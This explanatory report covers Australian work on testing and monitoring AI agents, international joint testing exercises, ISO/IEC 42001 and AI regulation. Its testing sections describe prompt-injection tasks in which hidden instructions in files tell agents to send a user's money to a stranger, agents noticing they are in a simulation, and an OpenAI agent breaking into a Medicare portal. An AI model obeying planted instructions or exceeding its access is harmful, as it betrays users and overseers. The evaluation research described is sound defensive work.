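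## Testing an AI system and watching it in use

Guardrails stop expected failures. To find unexpected ones, a team has to run the system on test cases, then with real users, and examine what it does. In 2024, Data61 researchers published a framework for deciding what to test, a procedure for testing AI agents, and a list of what to record while an agent works.

### Why a good model is not enough

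*An AI System Evaluation Framework for Advancing AI Safety* (Xia and Zhu, 2024) begins by defining its terms, because AI researchers, software engineers and governance specialists use the same words differently. It defines evaluation as any assessment against stated criteria, whether or not it involves running the software. Testing means running the software on test cases, each with an input, a procedure and an expected outcome. Verification checks a system against its written requirements, and validation checks whether it does what its users need. A system can pass verification and fail validation if the written requirements are wrong.

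The main complaint of Data61's researchers is that most evaluation covers only the model. The AI model in a self-parking car might recognise a parking space in every test photograph, but the car could still hit a pillar, because parking also takes precise steering and obstacle avoidance.

A system built on a language model can give a wrong answer even when the model works correctly. Data61 worked on an assistant for Australian tax professionals that searches the Australian Taxation Office's documents and gives what it finds to a model, which writes the answer. Suppose the tax office raises the hourly rate for working from home from 67 to 70 cents, but the search still returns last year's page. The model would answer 67 cents, and a test of the model alone would pass this answer because it matches the page.

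Now suppose the model answers 98 per cent of questions correctly when it has the right page, the search finds the right page 85 per cent of the time, and a wrong page always leads to a wrong answer. The share of correct answers is

0.98 × 0.85 ≈ 0.83

A perfect model would raise this only to 85 per cent, while a perfect search would raise it to 98 per cent. A team that tested only the model would probably spend its money on improving the model, even though improving the search could help more.

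A system can also be more dangerous than its model, since a model that writes a fraudulent email does less harm than an agent that can send it. Xia and Zhu therefore want both the model and the system tested. The company that trains a model should test it, because a flaw will reappear in every product built on it. The company that deploys a system has to test the whole system with its own tools, users and guardrails. Xia and Zhu warn that model makers' internal tests tend to leave deployers out.

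Their framework sets out what to evaluate, but they did not try it on a real system. They also left out how the AI and non-AI components fit together, which is where the fault in the tax assistant lies. Their criteria for guardrails overlap with the features in Data61's later guardrail taxonomy, but do not include how many bad actions each guardrail catches.

### From risks to test cases

For *Evaluation-Driven Development and Operations of LLM Agents* (2024), Data61 researchers reviewed 134 academic and 27 industry sources on testing agents built on large language models (LLMs). They found large differences between the two groups:

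| Practice | Academic sources | Industry sources |
|---|---|---|
| Tested only before release | 93% | 44% |
| Tested only or mainly the model | 66% | 15% |
| Used only fixed test cases | 98% | 81% |
| Used the results to improve the agent | 29% | 81% |
| Left all the marking to software | 88% | 44% |

The industry figures come from only 27 sources, and companies probably describe their own practice favourably. The figures for model testing may also be unreliable, because the paper gives exactly the same counts for whether studies measured only overall results, and one set may be a copying error. The figures on timing are clearer and suggest that researchers had paid little attention to how agents behave after release.

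The researchers' own procedure has four steps: plan the evaluation, write test cases, run tests before and after release, and use the results to improve the agent. The plan starts from what users want, what the law requires and how the agent works. The team then ranks the risks by how severe the harm would be, how sensitive the field is and how much risk stakeholders will accept. It can work forwards from a component to the harm a fault in it might cause, or backwards from a harm to the error rate allowed for each component. For the tax assistant, the worst risks were misleading advice and leaks of personal financial data.

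A test case turns such a risk into something a tester can run. For a similar assistant, the first few might be:

| Risk | Test | Passes if |
|---|---|---|
| Out-of-date advice | Ask about a rate that changed in July | The answer gives the new rate and cites the current page |
| Leaked client data | Enter one client's income, then ask about it from another account | The answer contains none of it |
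| Invented rules | Ask about a deduction that doesn't exist | The answer reports finding no such rule |

Teams can use public benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for comparing systems, but these rarely cover the details of a particular job. The tax project therefore built its own test cases with tax professionals and representatives of the tax office. Where real examples are scarce, a language model can write more, though the tax team had enough without generated ones.

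Deciding what counted as a right answer was harder, because advice on tax strategy can have several defensible answers, depending on how much risk the client will accept. The team particularly emphasised whether answers were relevant to the question. Relevance is easier to mark than correctness, but a relevant answer can still be wrong.

The team tested the search step separately from the final advice and found redundant searches and irrelevant citations. It changed the workflow and the retrieval guardrails to deal with these problems and to keep out sensitive or outdated tax information. The model belonged to another company, so the team changed only the parts around it. The researchers give no figures for how much the answers improved. They were involved mostly before release and tried the monitoring only in a simulated pilot.

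Kang and Wang (2026), in *Registry-Governed Agent Lifecycle*, apply the procedure on Amazon's AgentCore platform and extend it to decisions about when to register, promote or retire an agent.

### What 300 clean tests prove

Suppose a company tests its tax assistant on 300 questions before release and finds no wrong answers. If the true failure rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance of 300 clean results is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95 per cent upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

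(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

So the upper limit on the failure rate is about 1 per cent. If the rate were higher, the company would have had a more than 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure. But if accountants ask the assistant 10,000 questions a day, a 1 per cent failure rate means 100 wrong answers. The true number may be much lower, but the tests can't rule out 100.

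A handy approximation is to divide 3 by the number of clean tests. Other results give these limits:

| Result | 95% upper limit | Failures in 10,000 uses at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 failure in 300 tests | 1.6% | About 160 |
| 0 in 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 0 in 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 0 in 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |
| 0 in 300, but with 30 questions asked ten times each and repeats that add nothing | 9.5% | 950 |

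The last row shows why independence matters. If the assistant always gives the same answer to the same question, asking it ten times is no better than asking once, so the company has effectively run 30 tests.

The limit also applies only if the tests resemble real use. Suppose 5 per cent of real questions are about cross-border income and the assistant gets 40 per cent of those wrong, but the tests include no such questions. That makes 200 wrong answers a day, twice the supposed limit, and 30,000 more tests of the same kind wouldn't reveal them.

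More tests also mean more answers to mark. If a tax professional needs five minutes per answer, 300 answers take 25 hours and 30,000 take 2,500 hours. Companies therefore use other language models as judges, whose mistakes add to the uncertainty.

### What to record, and what it costs

After release, the company can learn from real questions if it keeps suitable records. Dong, Lu and Zhu (2024), in *AgentOps*, examined 17 tools for monitoring agents and similar applications. All 15 tools whose features they compared record an agent's steps and 13 support evaluation, but only six include guardrails.

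Dong and colleagues then listed what an agent's records should contain. A *trace* covers everything from the user's request to the final result, and consists of *spans* that each cover one operation, such as a search. Each span has a name, a start time, a duration, inputs, outputs and any errors. It also identifies the span it belongs to, so a reviewer can follow a tool call back to the plan behind it. *AgentArcEval*, the method the tax team used to analyse its assistant's design, likewise includes a log for each kind of step.

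Applied to a question about working from home, the list might look like this, with the main cost of each record added:

| Step | What to record | Fault it could reveal | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | The request and the agent's role | The agent answers for the wrong tax year | Privacy, because the request may name a client |
| Plan | The steps, constraints and earlier plans used | The plan has no step for checking the date | Staff time, because plans take judgement to read |
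| Tool call | The tool's name, version, settings, input and result | The search returned last year's page | Storage, if every copy of the page is kept |
| Model call | The model's name, version, settings, input and output | Answers changed after the supplier updated the model | Storage, because inputs repeat |
| Guardrail | What it acted on and what it did | It blocked a valid question | Privacy, because blocked text may be sensitive |
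| Evaluation | The test case, the measure and the result | Scores are falling | Staff time for marking |
| Result | The answer and the user's response | Accountants keep rejecting the advice | Privacy, because the answer may contain client data |

Storage is usually the smallest cost. If each question produces 20,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that a model processes) at about four bytes each, then 10,000 questions a day produce 0.8 gigabytes, or about 290 gigabytes a year. Careless recording can multiply this, because an agent usually sends its whole history to the model at every step. In a 50-step job that adds 1,000 tokens per step, the history comes to 50,000 tokens, but saving the full input at each step takes

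1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 50) = 1,275,000

tokens, about 25 times as many. Saving each piece once and pointing to it afterwards avoids the problem.

Keeping records makes privacy harder to protect, as with the ethical black box in the pattern catalogue. The company can replace names and tax file numbers with codes before saving anything, limit who can read the records, and delete the full text after a set period. But if a client complains after the text is deleted, the evidence may be gone.

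For long tasks, the worst problem is probably staff time. *Transect* (2026) describes a test in which a Claude Opus 4.7 agent received a research brief and had to produce a finished machine-learning paper. The main agent made 554 tool calls and started 79 sub-agents. The run generated 13 million tokens, 89 per cent of them by the sub-agents. At three-quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, one person would need about 650 hours, or 16 working weeks, to read all of them.

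So a reviewer needs help deciding where to look, and ordinary monitoring doesn't provide much. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) points out that a web service counts as healthy when it returns a success code, but an agent can return a success code with a wrong answer. Errors can also surface late, as when an out-of-date item in the agent's memory at step 3 causes a failure at step 18. Common tracing formats don't record how fresh a memory is. Dong and colleagues' list includes the knowledge an agent retrieves but doesn't mention its date, which the tax company would need to catch the old page. They acknowledge that they may have missed links between steps, and they haven't yet tried the list in real cases.

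Users can also help find failures. Few people press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, so it's often more reliable to record what users do, such as whether they accept or reject an answer, according to Dong and colleagues.

### Putting failures back into the tests

Suppose the records show that the assistant used last year's rate. The team adds that question to its test cases, fixes the search and runs the whole set again, because a fix can break something else. It can also update its safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough for its purpose. Some corrections can happen while the agent runs, such as trying another tool when one fails, but the Data61 researchers warn that too many adjustments could make an agent unstable.

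Once the team has tuned the assistant until it passes a question, that pass is weak evidence of how it will handle unfamiliar ones. The company therefore needs to set some questions aside for testing, and replace them once developers have used them to make changes. A large change to the assistant also weakens the evidence from the 300 clean tests, because the company ran them on the earlier version.

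A random sample of real use avoids part of the problem. If staff review 300 randomly chosen answers each month and find no errors, the 1 per cent limit applies to that month's questions, whatever they were about. The review takes 25 hours, and the reviewers still have to recognise wrong answers. They see errors only after the accountants have received them.

### Testing agents across countries

Data61 researchers have also helped governments work out how to test AI. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science brings together institutes from nine countries and the European Union, according to the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI 2026). It began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its first two joint testing exercises took place in November 2024 and February 2025 (UK AISI, *International joint testing exercise*).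 Data61 contributed to the February exercise, which tested whether models that seem safe in English are also safe in other languages (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Improving international testing of foundation AI models*, 2025).

The third exercise, published in July 2025, was about agents. The department's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) lists Data61 as one of five Australian contributors, and Dong and Lu are among the named contributors to the full report. The organisers wanted to improve testing methods rather than rank models, and they didn't name the models they used.

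Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) describe two strands of testing in *International Joint Testing Exercise*. In the first, led by Singapore, two models acted as agents in tests of fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Model A was large and closed, and Model B was smaller, with weights anyone could download. Each was tested on 156 tasks in each of nine languages: English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. The tools were simulated, so no real money was at risk.

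In some tasks, the user asked for something harmful, such as a fake identity, and the agent was supposed to refuse. In others, the request was harmless but a file or web page contained a hidden instruction, such as one to send the user's money to a stranger. The rest were harmless requests with a trap, such as posting a list of tweets when one contained a password.

Model A passed an average of 46 per cent of tasks, ranging from 33 to 57 per cent depending on the language. Model B averaged 23 per cent, ranging from 14 to 35 per cent. In the earlier exercise, which tested conversation, the best pass rates reached about 99 per cent. The lower pass rates for agents probably mean that agents are harder to make safe, though the two exercises used different models and topics.

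The pass rate reflects more than safety, because an agent also failed a harmless task if it refused to do it or couldn't work the tools. In English, about 30 per cent of harmless tasks ended in such execution failures. With 156 tasks, a pass rate of 46 per cent in one language has a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way. Many of the differences between languages could therefore be due to chance, especially since each combination of model and language had only one run.

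The Farsi results show that a single score can be misleading. On leaks of sensitive information, Model B scored eight points higher in Farsi than in English. The Canadian team that analysed the results attributed this apparent safety to the agents being worse at following hidden instructions in Farsi and at using the translated tools. The team expects the models to become less safe in Farsi as they become more capable. A better scoring method would separate agents that refuse to do harm from agents that try and fail.

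Two other models, C and D, judged the agents' work, and people marked the same records without seeing the models' verdicts. Model C disagreed with the people on 15 to 36 per cent of tasks, depending on the language, and Model D on 23 to 41 per cent. The judges were usually too lenient. They classed a request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless, and some passed agents that had begun a harmful task and then paused to ask a question. If a judge missed one failure in four, a clean result on 300 tests would put the upper limit on the failure rate at 1.3 per cent instead of 1 per cent. If it always missed a certain kind of failure, the tests would put no limit on the rate of that kind.

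Seah and colleagues recommend reporting results separately for each kind of task, agreeing in advance on how to judge ambiguous cases, and reading the agent's steps as well as its answer. The annotators didn't always agree, for instance, on whether it was acceptable to send someone's personal data to a doctor without removing the name. Realistic tools matter as well. Agents used the normal search format for the software site GitHub, which the simulated version didn't support, and a few agents' replies described their task as a simulation.

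### Lessons from hacking puzzles

The UK led the second strand, on cybersecurity, and ran the tests with the EU's AI Office and Australia. Two more models, E and F, tried puzzles in which an agent has to find a hidden string by breaking into a system or decoding a file. Each model had ten attempts at each of 79 tasks from a set called Intercode and 40 harder ones from Cybench. In one baseline comparison, Model E succeeded in 67.5 per cent of its Intercode attempts and Model F in 56.5 per cent. On Cybench, their success rates were 10.5 and 8.2 per cent.

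The testers varied the prompts, tools, token limits and *temperature*, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. Most of these changes had little effect on success, and the choice of puzzle set mattered far more. When the testers doubled the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million, the agents solved almost no extra tasks. When the testers removed the tool for running Python programs, the agents mostly ran Python through the command line instead.

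Higher temperatures hurt one model, but Seah and colleagues call it Model E in their results and Model F in their recommendations. Whichever model was affected, their advice to try several settings on a few tasks before the full test is sensible.

Single attempts turned out to be a poor guide. Model F solved 45 of the 79 Intercode tasks on some attempts and failed them on others, and Model E did the same on 39. The uncertainty shrank over the first five attempts and then levelled off. For a hacker, one success may be enough. If an agent has a 20 per cent chance of success each time and its attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is

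1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89

Some failures were the testers' fault. One puzzle's instructions named a file "encrypt.txt" when the real file was "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. In another puzzle, the agent couldn't download a file that opened normally in a browser. A keyword search found signs of such problems in 40 per cent of Model F's failed attempts and 13 per cent of Model E's. The tasks could still be solved in other ways, so a more capable model would probably have solved many of them anyway.

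Testers looking for dangerous abilities are reassured when a model fails a task, so a broken test makes the model look safer than it is. Seah and colleagues recommend checking that each task can be solved and considering whether to exclude the results when problems with the test environment repeatedly interfere. Keyword searches and language models can pick out suspicious runs, but both make mistakes, and a person had to use a web browser to establish that the apparently missing file was there.

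## From research to national guidance and ISO standards

A company that has tested its AI tax assistant still has to decide whether it has done enough, and may have to defend that decision to a client or a court. A Data61 paper is of limited help, because CSIRO has no authority over companies. National guidance and international standards carry more weight, and Data61's researchers have contributed to both.

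### The Voluntary AI Safety Standard

In January 2024, when the National AI Centre was still part of CSIRO, the federal government promised to work with industry on a voluntary standard for AI safety. Within two months, CSIRO and its partners, mainly the Human Technology Institute at the University of Technology Sydney, had held at least a dozen roundtables, according to InnovationAus' *CSIRO teams with UTS on AI safety standard*. The centre then moved to the industry department, which published the *Voluntary AI Safety Standard* (2024) on 5 September.

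The Standard's ten guardrails are organisational practices, not software that checks an agent. They cover accountability, risk management, data protection and quality, testing and monitoring, human control, telling users about AI, letting people challenge decisions, sharing information with suppliers and customers, keeping records, and consulting the people affected. The department aligned the first nine with mandatory guardrails it was proposing at the same time for high-risk uses of AI. The tenth mandatory guardrail instead called for a conformity assessment, a formal check that a system meets the rules.

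The department illustrates testing with an invented manufacturer, ManufaxCo, whose AI system watches warehouses for hazards. A pilot produces too many false alarms because the lighting and equipment differ from those in the training data, and the voice recognition works poorly for some workers' accents. The company retrains the system and buys a different voice model. After the wider roll-out, the system misses hazards from new machinery and workers report near misses, so the company retrains it again. Because the example is invented, it isn't evidence that a real company following the Standard would notice such problems in time.

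The department thanked its partners Data61, the Human Technology Institute and Gradient Institute for their "extensive knowledge, experience and expertise". CSIRO had also published a report on foundation models in March 2024, but it mainly covered productivity and whether Australia needs its own models, not the controls a company should put around a model.

### Six practices in place of ten guardrails

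The National AI Centre's *Guidance for AI Adoption* (2025) replaced the Standard on 21 October 2025 and condensed its ten guardrails into six practices. A short version, Foundations, lists 30 actions for organisations new to AI and marks 13 as places to start. A longer version for governance and technical specialists covers both developers and organisations that deploy AI.

| Practice | Some of the first actions | Closest of the Standard's guardrails | Closest step in Data61's work |
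|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Decide who is accountable | Put a senior leader in charge and write an AI policy | 1 | Accountability contracts and risk committees |
| 2. Understand impacts and plan accordingly | Work out who could be affected and let them challenge decisions | 7, 10 | User stories, and the question bank's fairness and contestability questions |
| 3. Measure and manage risks | Screen AI systems for unacceptable risks | 2 | The question bank, risk ratings and risk register |
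| 4. Share essential information | Keep a register of AI systems and disclose their use | 6, 8, 9 | Bill of materials and model cards |
| 5. Test and monitor | Ask suppliers for proof of testing, test before release and monitor afterwards | 3, 4 | Acceptance tests, agent evaluation and AgentOps |
| 6. Maintain human control | Make sure people can pause, override, roll back or shut down a system | 5 | AI mode switcher, human reflection and runtime guardrails |

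The matches are in subject matter and don't prove that any wording came from Data61. For example, Practice 6 closely resembles the AI mode switcher, but engineers were using off-switches and overrides long before Data61 collected them.

According to the acknowledgements, Gradient Institute developed the short version with the National AI Centre. More than 160 organisations took part in consultations on the longer one, and the centre singled out the same three partners as before. CSIRO's *Collaboration with the National AI Centre* states that Data61's Privacy Technology Group led the material on transparency and explainability, which belongs to practice 4. Lu leads a different group, which produced most of the patterns and questions. CSIRO's (2025) statement that it "has developed" the Guidance in partnership with the centre therefore somewhat overstates its role.

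The Guidance improves on the question bank in at least two ways. Few of the bank's questions were about contestability, but the Guidance's 13 starting actions include a channel for challenging decisions. Under the longer version, assessors should also consider what would happen if the organisation didn't use the AI system, which a matrix of likelihood and consequence leaves out. For the lender, rejecting a biased model would leave decisions to loan officers who have their own biases.

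In *Connecting principles and practice* (2023), Zhu argued that patterns are more useful than "best practices" because they record drawbacks as well as benefits. The Guidance nevertheless went back to best practices. Practice 6, for example, calls for a way to switch off an AI system but omits the drawbacks that the pattern catalogue lists for such switches. The reason was probably brevity, since most of the businesses the National AI Centre consulted wanted something more streamlined.

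### The committee behind ISO/IEC 42001

Much of the Standard draws on ISO/IEC 42001, which appears in about 70 per cent of the Standard's 94 endnotes. ISO/IEC 42001 is a management-system standard published in December 2023. It specifies how an organisation should run its AI work but does not set a performance level for the AI.

The committee that wrote it, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, is part of JTC 1, the joint technical committee for information technology of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). ISO and the IEC created the subcommittee in 2017 to write standards on AI, including terminology, data quality, risk management and trustworthiness.

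The subcommittee's members are national standards bodies. Standards Australia represents Australia, and a committee of Australian experts prepares the country's comments and votes. Each participating country has one vote, and a draft standard passes if at least two-thirds of the participating members' votes are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. Australia's influence therefore depends mostly on the comments its experts make and the text they volunteer to write. Standards Australia has adopted ISO/IEC 42001 without changes as an Australian standard.

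Zhu's biography in his 2023 article says that he contributed to Standards Australia's AI trustworthiness committee. He also belonged to an OECD expert group on AI risk and accountability. These roles don't show that Data61 helped to write ISO/IEC 42001. The traceable influence is from the standard to Data61, which drew on it for its question bank.

### What an auditor checks

A company can follow ISO/IEC 42001 on its own or pay a certification body to audit its compliance. ISO does not issue certificates. The auditors usually read the company's documents first, then interview staff and examine records. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a smaller audit each year. An annex to the standard contains 38 controls, and a company can leave out any it doesn't need if it explains why.

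For the maker of the tax assistant, an audit might look like this:

| What the auditor checks | Evidence | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Managers have set a policy and assigned responsibilities | Signed policy, job descriptions | Whether they would delay a profitable release |
| The company assesses risks and effects on people, and repeats the assessments | Dated assessments, risk register | Whether it overlooked a serious risk |
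| Staff have the skills they need | Training records, qualifications | Whether they use them under pressure |
| The company tests the assistant against its own criteria | Test plan, results, approval | Whether the criteria are strict enough |
| It monitors the assistant and audits itself | Logs, internal audit reports | Whether it misses errors that users don't notice |
| It corrects problems and their causes | Record of the outdated tax rate and the change to the search | How many clients received the old rate |

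The company sets its own maximum error rate. It might decide that up to 5 per cent of answers may be wrong, test the assistant, measure 4.8 per cent and file the result. The auditor could object if this limit contradicted the company's own risk assessment, but otherwise the company has followed its procedure. At 10,000 questions a day, the certified assistant would give 480 wrong answers, while a competitor without a certificate might give ten.

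Auditors also work from samples. Suppose a bank has 40 AI systems, three of them without a risk assessment, and the auditor examines six chosen at random. The chance of picking none of the three is

(37/40) × (36/39) × (35/38) × (34/37) × (33/36) × (32/35) ≈ 0.61

so the auditor would more likely than not miss the problem. An experienced auditor would look first at the riskiest systems, which improves the odds for the ones that matter most. Buyers should also read the scope of a certificate, because it may cover only one part of a company.

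In 2021, Data61's researchers criticised risk assessments that are done only once. Management systems help with this problem because an auditor returns every year and asks for the latest assessment. A certificate is therefore reasonable evidence that a company looks for problems and deals with them in an orderly way, but an accounting firm that wants to know how often the company's AI assistant is wrong still has to ask for the test results.

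### What firms say and what they have done

The best Australian data on uptake come from the *Australian Responsible AI Index 2025* (2025), produced by the research company Fifth Quadrant and sponsored by the National AI Centre. In April and May 2025, seven months after the Standard came out, Fifth Quadrant ran an online survey of 418 people who make decisions about AI strategy. Their organisations all had at least 20 employees and were using or introducing AI.

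Organisations rated their own performance and agreed or disagreed with statements about their ethics. They also reported which of 45 practices they had put in place:

| Subject | What they said about themselves | What they reported having done |
|---|---|---|
| Challenging AI decisions | 80% agreed that they had a timely process for this | 36% had developed a formal process |
| Human control | 58% were highly confident | 37% had ways for people to intervene in AI decisions |
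| Testing | 54% were highly confident | 34% tested regularly and rigorously |
| Keeping records | 52% were highly confident | 32% kept structured records of AI use |
| Telling people about AI | 54% were highly confident | 41% had informed customers, staff or others |

The National AI Centre reports that, across the whole survey, 78 per cent of respondents agreed with the ethical statements, while 29 per cent had implemented the relevant practices.

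The comparison on challenging decisions is the most convincing because both questions were about nearly the same thing. At least 44 per cent of the organisations agreed that they had a process, even though they had not developed a formal one. Some may have an informal process, such as a manager who takes calls. The other gaps are harder to interpret, because an organisation can rate its confidence highly without claiming to have adopted a particular practice.

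The size of these gaps also depends on the practice chosen. Fifth Quadrant reports a 35-point gap for human oversight because it compares the 58 per cent with the 23 per cent that had special controls for autonomous or self-learning systems. The gap is 21 points using the more ordinary measure in the table. Fifth Quadrant also reports a 33-point gap for testing and monitoring, although its own figures for that category differ by only about 22 points.

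The answers about standards are even less reliable. Thirty-six per cent of organisations said they had the ISO management-system standard, ISO/IEC 42001, in place, and 33 per cent said the same of the Voluntary AI Safety Standard. But only 25 per cent had clearly designated roles for the responsible use of AI, which ISO/IEC 42001 requires. At least 11 per cent of the sample, or about 46 organisations, therefore claimed to have the ISO standard in place without meeting one of its basic requirements. Many respondents probably meant that they had read it or used parts of it.

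Fifth Quadrant turns the answers into a score out of 100, and the average was 43. An organisation earns two points for each practice it has adopted and one for each it only plans to adopt. One that had adopted no practices but planned to adopt them all would score 50, enough for the second-highest category, "Implementing". The scores therefore overstate what organisations actually do.

The trend is unclear. The share of organisations in the top category, "Leading", rose from 8 to 12 per cent in a year, which the National AI Centre reports as progress. But each survey covered about 415 organisations, so the rise is just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the average score fell by a point. Organisations with 1,000 or more employees scored 47 on average, and those with 20 to 99 scored 40.

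About two-thirds of the organisations used AI systems from outside suppliers, but only 21 per cent had assessed a supplier's claims about the performance of models whose workings they couldn't see. Asking for proof of testing is now one of the Guidance's first actions.

Fifth Quadrant later offered its index as an online self-assessment, which nearly 250 organisations completed. *Most Australian AI has no safety net* reports that they averaged 44 and takes the closeness to the survey's average of 43 as a sign that the figure fairly represents the country. But the self-assessment had larger shares of organisations at both extremes, with 31 per cent in the lowest category and 21 per cent in the highest, compared with 17 and 12 per cent in the survey. The two groups may have different mixtures of strong and weak organisations that happen to give similar averages.

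In the self-assessment, 45 per cent of the organisations had a risk or governance committee, but only 20 per cent had robust ways to detect new problems in a live system, and 21 per cent had a remedy for members of the public whom the system harmed. In the pattern catalogue's terms, organisations have been quicker to adopt governance patterns than checks that run while a system is in use. Committees are easier to set up than these checks and easier to show to outsiders.

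Other surveys give a similar impression. In a survey for the software company SAP, 22 per cent of Australian organisations called themselves mostly or fully ready in AI governance (Tarre 2026, *Australia lags on AI governance as adoption races ahead*). The survey covered more than 2,600 business leaders in 13 countries, so only about 200 may have been Australian, and SAP sells software to companies that want to improve their readiness. The main index leaves out very small firms. A monthly survey for the National AI Centre covers at least 400 small and medium businesses, and the centre concluded from the summer 2025–26 results that these businesses need practical, accessible support (National AI Centre's *AI adoption insights*).

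None of these surveys involved an inspection. Respondents who overstate their confidence may also overstate their practices, so the figures in the right-hand column of the table are more likely to be too high than too low.

### A trial with the auditors

CSIRO is also working with the Audit Office of New South Wales, which examines the state government's finances and performance, to explore how AI could help with audits. The project combines AI tools with the office's existing review procedures, partly to learn how people can supervise such tools. According to CSIRO, the state's Auditor-General, Bola Oyetunji, called the early signs encouraging and hopes to use AI for prediction and for making sense of large collections of documents.

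An audit office is a good place to study human oversight, because its staff must already support their findings with evidence and have their work reviewed. But the only public evidence so far is the partners' opinions. A stronger test would be to run the tools on the files of 20 finished audits and count how many of the auditors' findings they recover, how many false leads they produce, and how long it takes to check them. The office would also need to know whether auditors who start from an AI summary miss things they would have found by reading the files.

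### Guidance or law

For two years the government's main question was whether voluntary guidance was enough. Its September 2024 paper proposed a definition of high-risk AI, ten mandatory guardrails and several ways to enforce them (Gradient Institute, *Australian Government releases mandatory AI guardrails paper and voluntary AI safety standard*, 2024). Much of the technology industry did not oppose the proposal. The Australian Information Industry Association (AIIA, 2024) welcomed it because it would give companies confidence and certainty, and urged the government to act promptly.

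The National AI Plan of December 2025 took a different approach. In its chapter *Keep Australians safe*, the government said that established laws would remain the foundation for dealing with AI risks and that existing regulators would stay in charge of their own fields. It argued that most Australian law is technology-neutral, so a company that misleads customers breaks consumer law whether a person or a chatbot wrote the message. It also cited a Treasury review, which had found that buyers of AI products have the same strong protections as buyers of other goods. The government added that regulators know their industries and that targeted changes can follow as new harms appear. The plan also set up the AI Safety Institute, and the government promised to intervene without hesitation if more regulation was needed. In a reply to a Senate committee, the Australian Government (2026) repeated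 its commitment to keep reviewing and adapting the law.

Another argument for guidance over legislation is that it is easier to change. The centre replaced the Standard after 13 months, and a law with ten detailed guardrails would probably have taken longer to revise. Mandatory rules can also burden small firms more, since they already score lower on responsible AI and have fewer people to do the paperwork.

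One argument for binding rules is that publishing clearer advice may not be enough, since the survey found that only 36 per cent of organisations had a formal way to challenge AI decisions a year after the Standard was in preparation. A careful firm also bears costs that careless competitors avoid, and the people at risk often have no say in which firm's system assesses them.

The most important disagreement is probably about timing. If a bank's model refuses someone a loan because of her race or age, existing law already gives her a claim. But to use it, she has to suspect discrimination, and she may not even know that the bank used a model. A mandatory version of the Standard's sixth and seventh guardrails would have required the bank to tell her it used one and give her a way to object. From 10 December 2026, privacy law will close part of this gap by requiring more transparency about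 some automated decisions. Supporters of existing law can cite this as the kind of targeted fix they prefer, while their critics can reply that it took a new legal duty.

Both sides also appeal to certainty. The AIIA expected new rules to make companies' obligations clear, while the National AI Plan noted that businesses were unsure about liability and proposed to explain how existing law applies. Explaining current law is quicker, but it can't create new duties. The surveys also don't show that mandatory guardrails would have worked better. Many organisations that say they have adopted ISO/IEC 42001 appear not to meet it, and a legal requirement could have the same result unless someone checks compliance.

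In July 2026 the government moved towards more legislation in specific areas. GovTech Review's *Government's AI safety priorities announced* (2026) lists five priorities: a digital duty of care that would make AI companies build in safety, further privacy reform, safety at work, consumer protection, and rules for automated decisions by federal agencies. Consumer protection includes purchases by AI agents and surveillance pricing, in which a shop sets prices using data about each customer.

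### The planned regulator

On 10 November 2026, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced a dedicated AI safety regulator and legislated standards for every frontier AI company that wants to operate in Australia, according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026). Frontier AI means the most advanced models available. The announcement followed an OpenAI agent's break-in to a Medicare statistics portal in June. Albanese argued that the law has to catch up with a fast-changing technology and, where possible, get ahead of it.

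The proposed duties go well beyond the Guidance. Developers would have to maintain security controls throughout development and deployment, assess risks, let third parties evaluate their models and keep disclosing their safety frameworks, as White reports in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*. They would also have to promptly report incidents to the government, including when a model acts against its developer's intentions. The regulator could penalise companies that broke these rules or refused independent checks.

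On the same day, the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review into how it handles cyber incidents involving AI. One is to consider changes to criminal law, including an offence of "failure to prevent" harm. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the offence would apply when a company's model engages in harmful conduct and the company did not take reasonable steps to prevent it. Courts might then look to guidance and ISO standards to decide what counts as "reasonable steps", which could give these voluntary documents more force than they have now.

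The recommendations are not yet law. According to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026), the review recommends that officials consider incident reporting but does not itself create a duty to report. By 20 November, the government had not set penalty amounts or a timetable for legislation and planned to consult further first, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Advances Planned AI Safety Regulator After Medicare Access Incident* (2026).

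The new rules would also leave much of the older dispute unsettled, because they are aimed at different companies:

| Measure | Whom it covers | Status in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance for AI Adoption | Any organisation that develops or deploys AI | Published, voluntary |
| Mandatory guardrails of 2024 | Developers and deployers of high-risk AI | Proposed, not enacted |
| Privacy, consumer, discrimination and other existing law | Organisations in general, whether or not they use AI | In force |
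| Digital duty of care | AI companies | Planned legislation |
| Frontier AI standards and regulator | Companies with the most advanced models | Announced, no bill yet |

The 2024 proposal would probably have covered a bank that uses an ordinary credit-scoring model. Under the 2026 plan, the bank would still be subject to existing law but could choose whether to follow the Guidance, because it is not a frontier AI company. The government has so far planned binding safety standards for what it sees as the newest danger, and these would not cover most of the organisations in Fifth Quadrant's surveys.

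The AI Safety Institute, not CSIRO, would carry out the independent assessments of frontier models. CSIRO would most likely contribute through its research partnerships with the institute, which already include work on alignment. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the people to test models and investigate incidents would come from, and how anyone would know they were capable. Some of these people could come from CSIRO's teams, though Data61's recent staff losses fell most heavily on early-career researchers.

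## Whether the approach holds for more capable AI systems

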